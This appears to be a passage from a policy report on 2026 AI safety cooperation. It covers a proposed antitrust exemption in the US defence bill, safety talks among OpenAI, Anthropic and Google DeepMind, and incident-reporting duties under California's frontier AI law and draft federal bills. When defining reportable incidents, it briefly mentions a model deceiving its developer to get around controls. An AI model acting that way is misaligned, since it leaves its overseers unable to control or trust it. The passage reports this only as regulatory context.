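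Supporters of the Banks–Schiff bill tried to pass it as part of the annual defence bill. Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year. That same week, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), a Bloomberg article carried by Claims Journal, cited an unnamed source who said the Banks–Schiff bill was part of the defence bill.

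The exemption's inclusion in a draft did not guarantee that it would become law. On 4 December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* cited unnamed sources who expected the final package to be released within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the exemption had a good chance of becoming law if it was still in the text, which the public could not yet tell in early December.

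### The talks of September 2026

On 15 September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver. He cited the airline industry as a precedent for rivals helping each other with safety.

PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a narrow waiver. The two positions conflict less than they appear to if the companies had different kinds of cooperation in mind. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* reports that the talks seemed to concern safety cooperation, not an agreement to slow development. Existing law probably allows safety cooperation. In October, however, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption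 Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption so that they could slow development together. Lehane's statement does not show that such a plan would be lawful without an exemption.

Officials were mostly sceptical of an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law allowed enough safety cooperation and offered to meet any developer with a concern. His department was reportedly considering new guidance.

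Some smaller technology companies also objected that a waiver could entrench the largest developers. A slowdown could preserve the lead of whoever is ahead when it begins, and large companies could agree on safety standards that start-ups cannot afford. The objection is weaker against sharing findings, if smaller companies can receive them too. A members-only exchange gives the biggest developers safety knowledge that their smaller competitors lack, so opening the Forum's exchange to more companies would partly address the objection.

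The debate over slowing down was still unresolved in the autumn. On 17 November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether a coordinated slowdown should count as ordinary safety cooperation or needed special protection.

### Duties to report incidents

A legal duty can make companies disclose incidents they would withhold from a voluntary exchange. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

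| | Frontier Model Forum agreement | California's law |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Six companies that chose to sign | Developers of models above a computing threshold |
| What they send | Weaknesses, threats and capabilities of concern, at any time | Reports of critical incidents after they happen |
| Who receives it | Other members | A state agency |
| If a company sends nothing | No known penalty | Large developers face fines of up to $1 million per violation |

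The law is better than the Forum's agreement at stopping a company from hiding a serious incident, but it covers far less. Critical incidents under the law include loss of control of a model that results in death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. A break-in that hurts nobody and involves no such deception might not count. Most safety findings, such as a better way to test for dangerous behaviour, would not count either.

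Rivals also learn little from the reports. The state can keep them confidential, and from 2027 it must publish a yearly summary that does not identify companies. A summary may show that a type of failure is becoming common without explaining how to prevent it. The maximum fine is small for a company with billions of dollars in revenue, so fear of public exposure may do more than the fine to make companies comply.

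The Forum argues that companies should formally report serious incidents and voluntarily share near misses and early warnings with each other. It warns that companies will share less if taking part in an exchange can trigger a duty to report. The risk is real, because telling a rival about an incident creates a record that the company knew of it. But the Forum represents companies that would have to file the reports, and they would benefit if lawmakers defined incidents narrowly. Lawmakers could protect voluntary warnings from use as evidence while still requiring a separate report of any serious incident.

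The United States still had no general federal duty of this kind in November 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would require the largest developers to report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million a day (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would have stopped states from imposing new incident-reporting duties. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised version that would let states keep laws that protect the public more than the federal one. She had not released the full text by 29 November.
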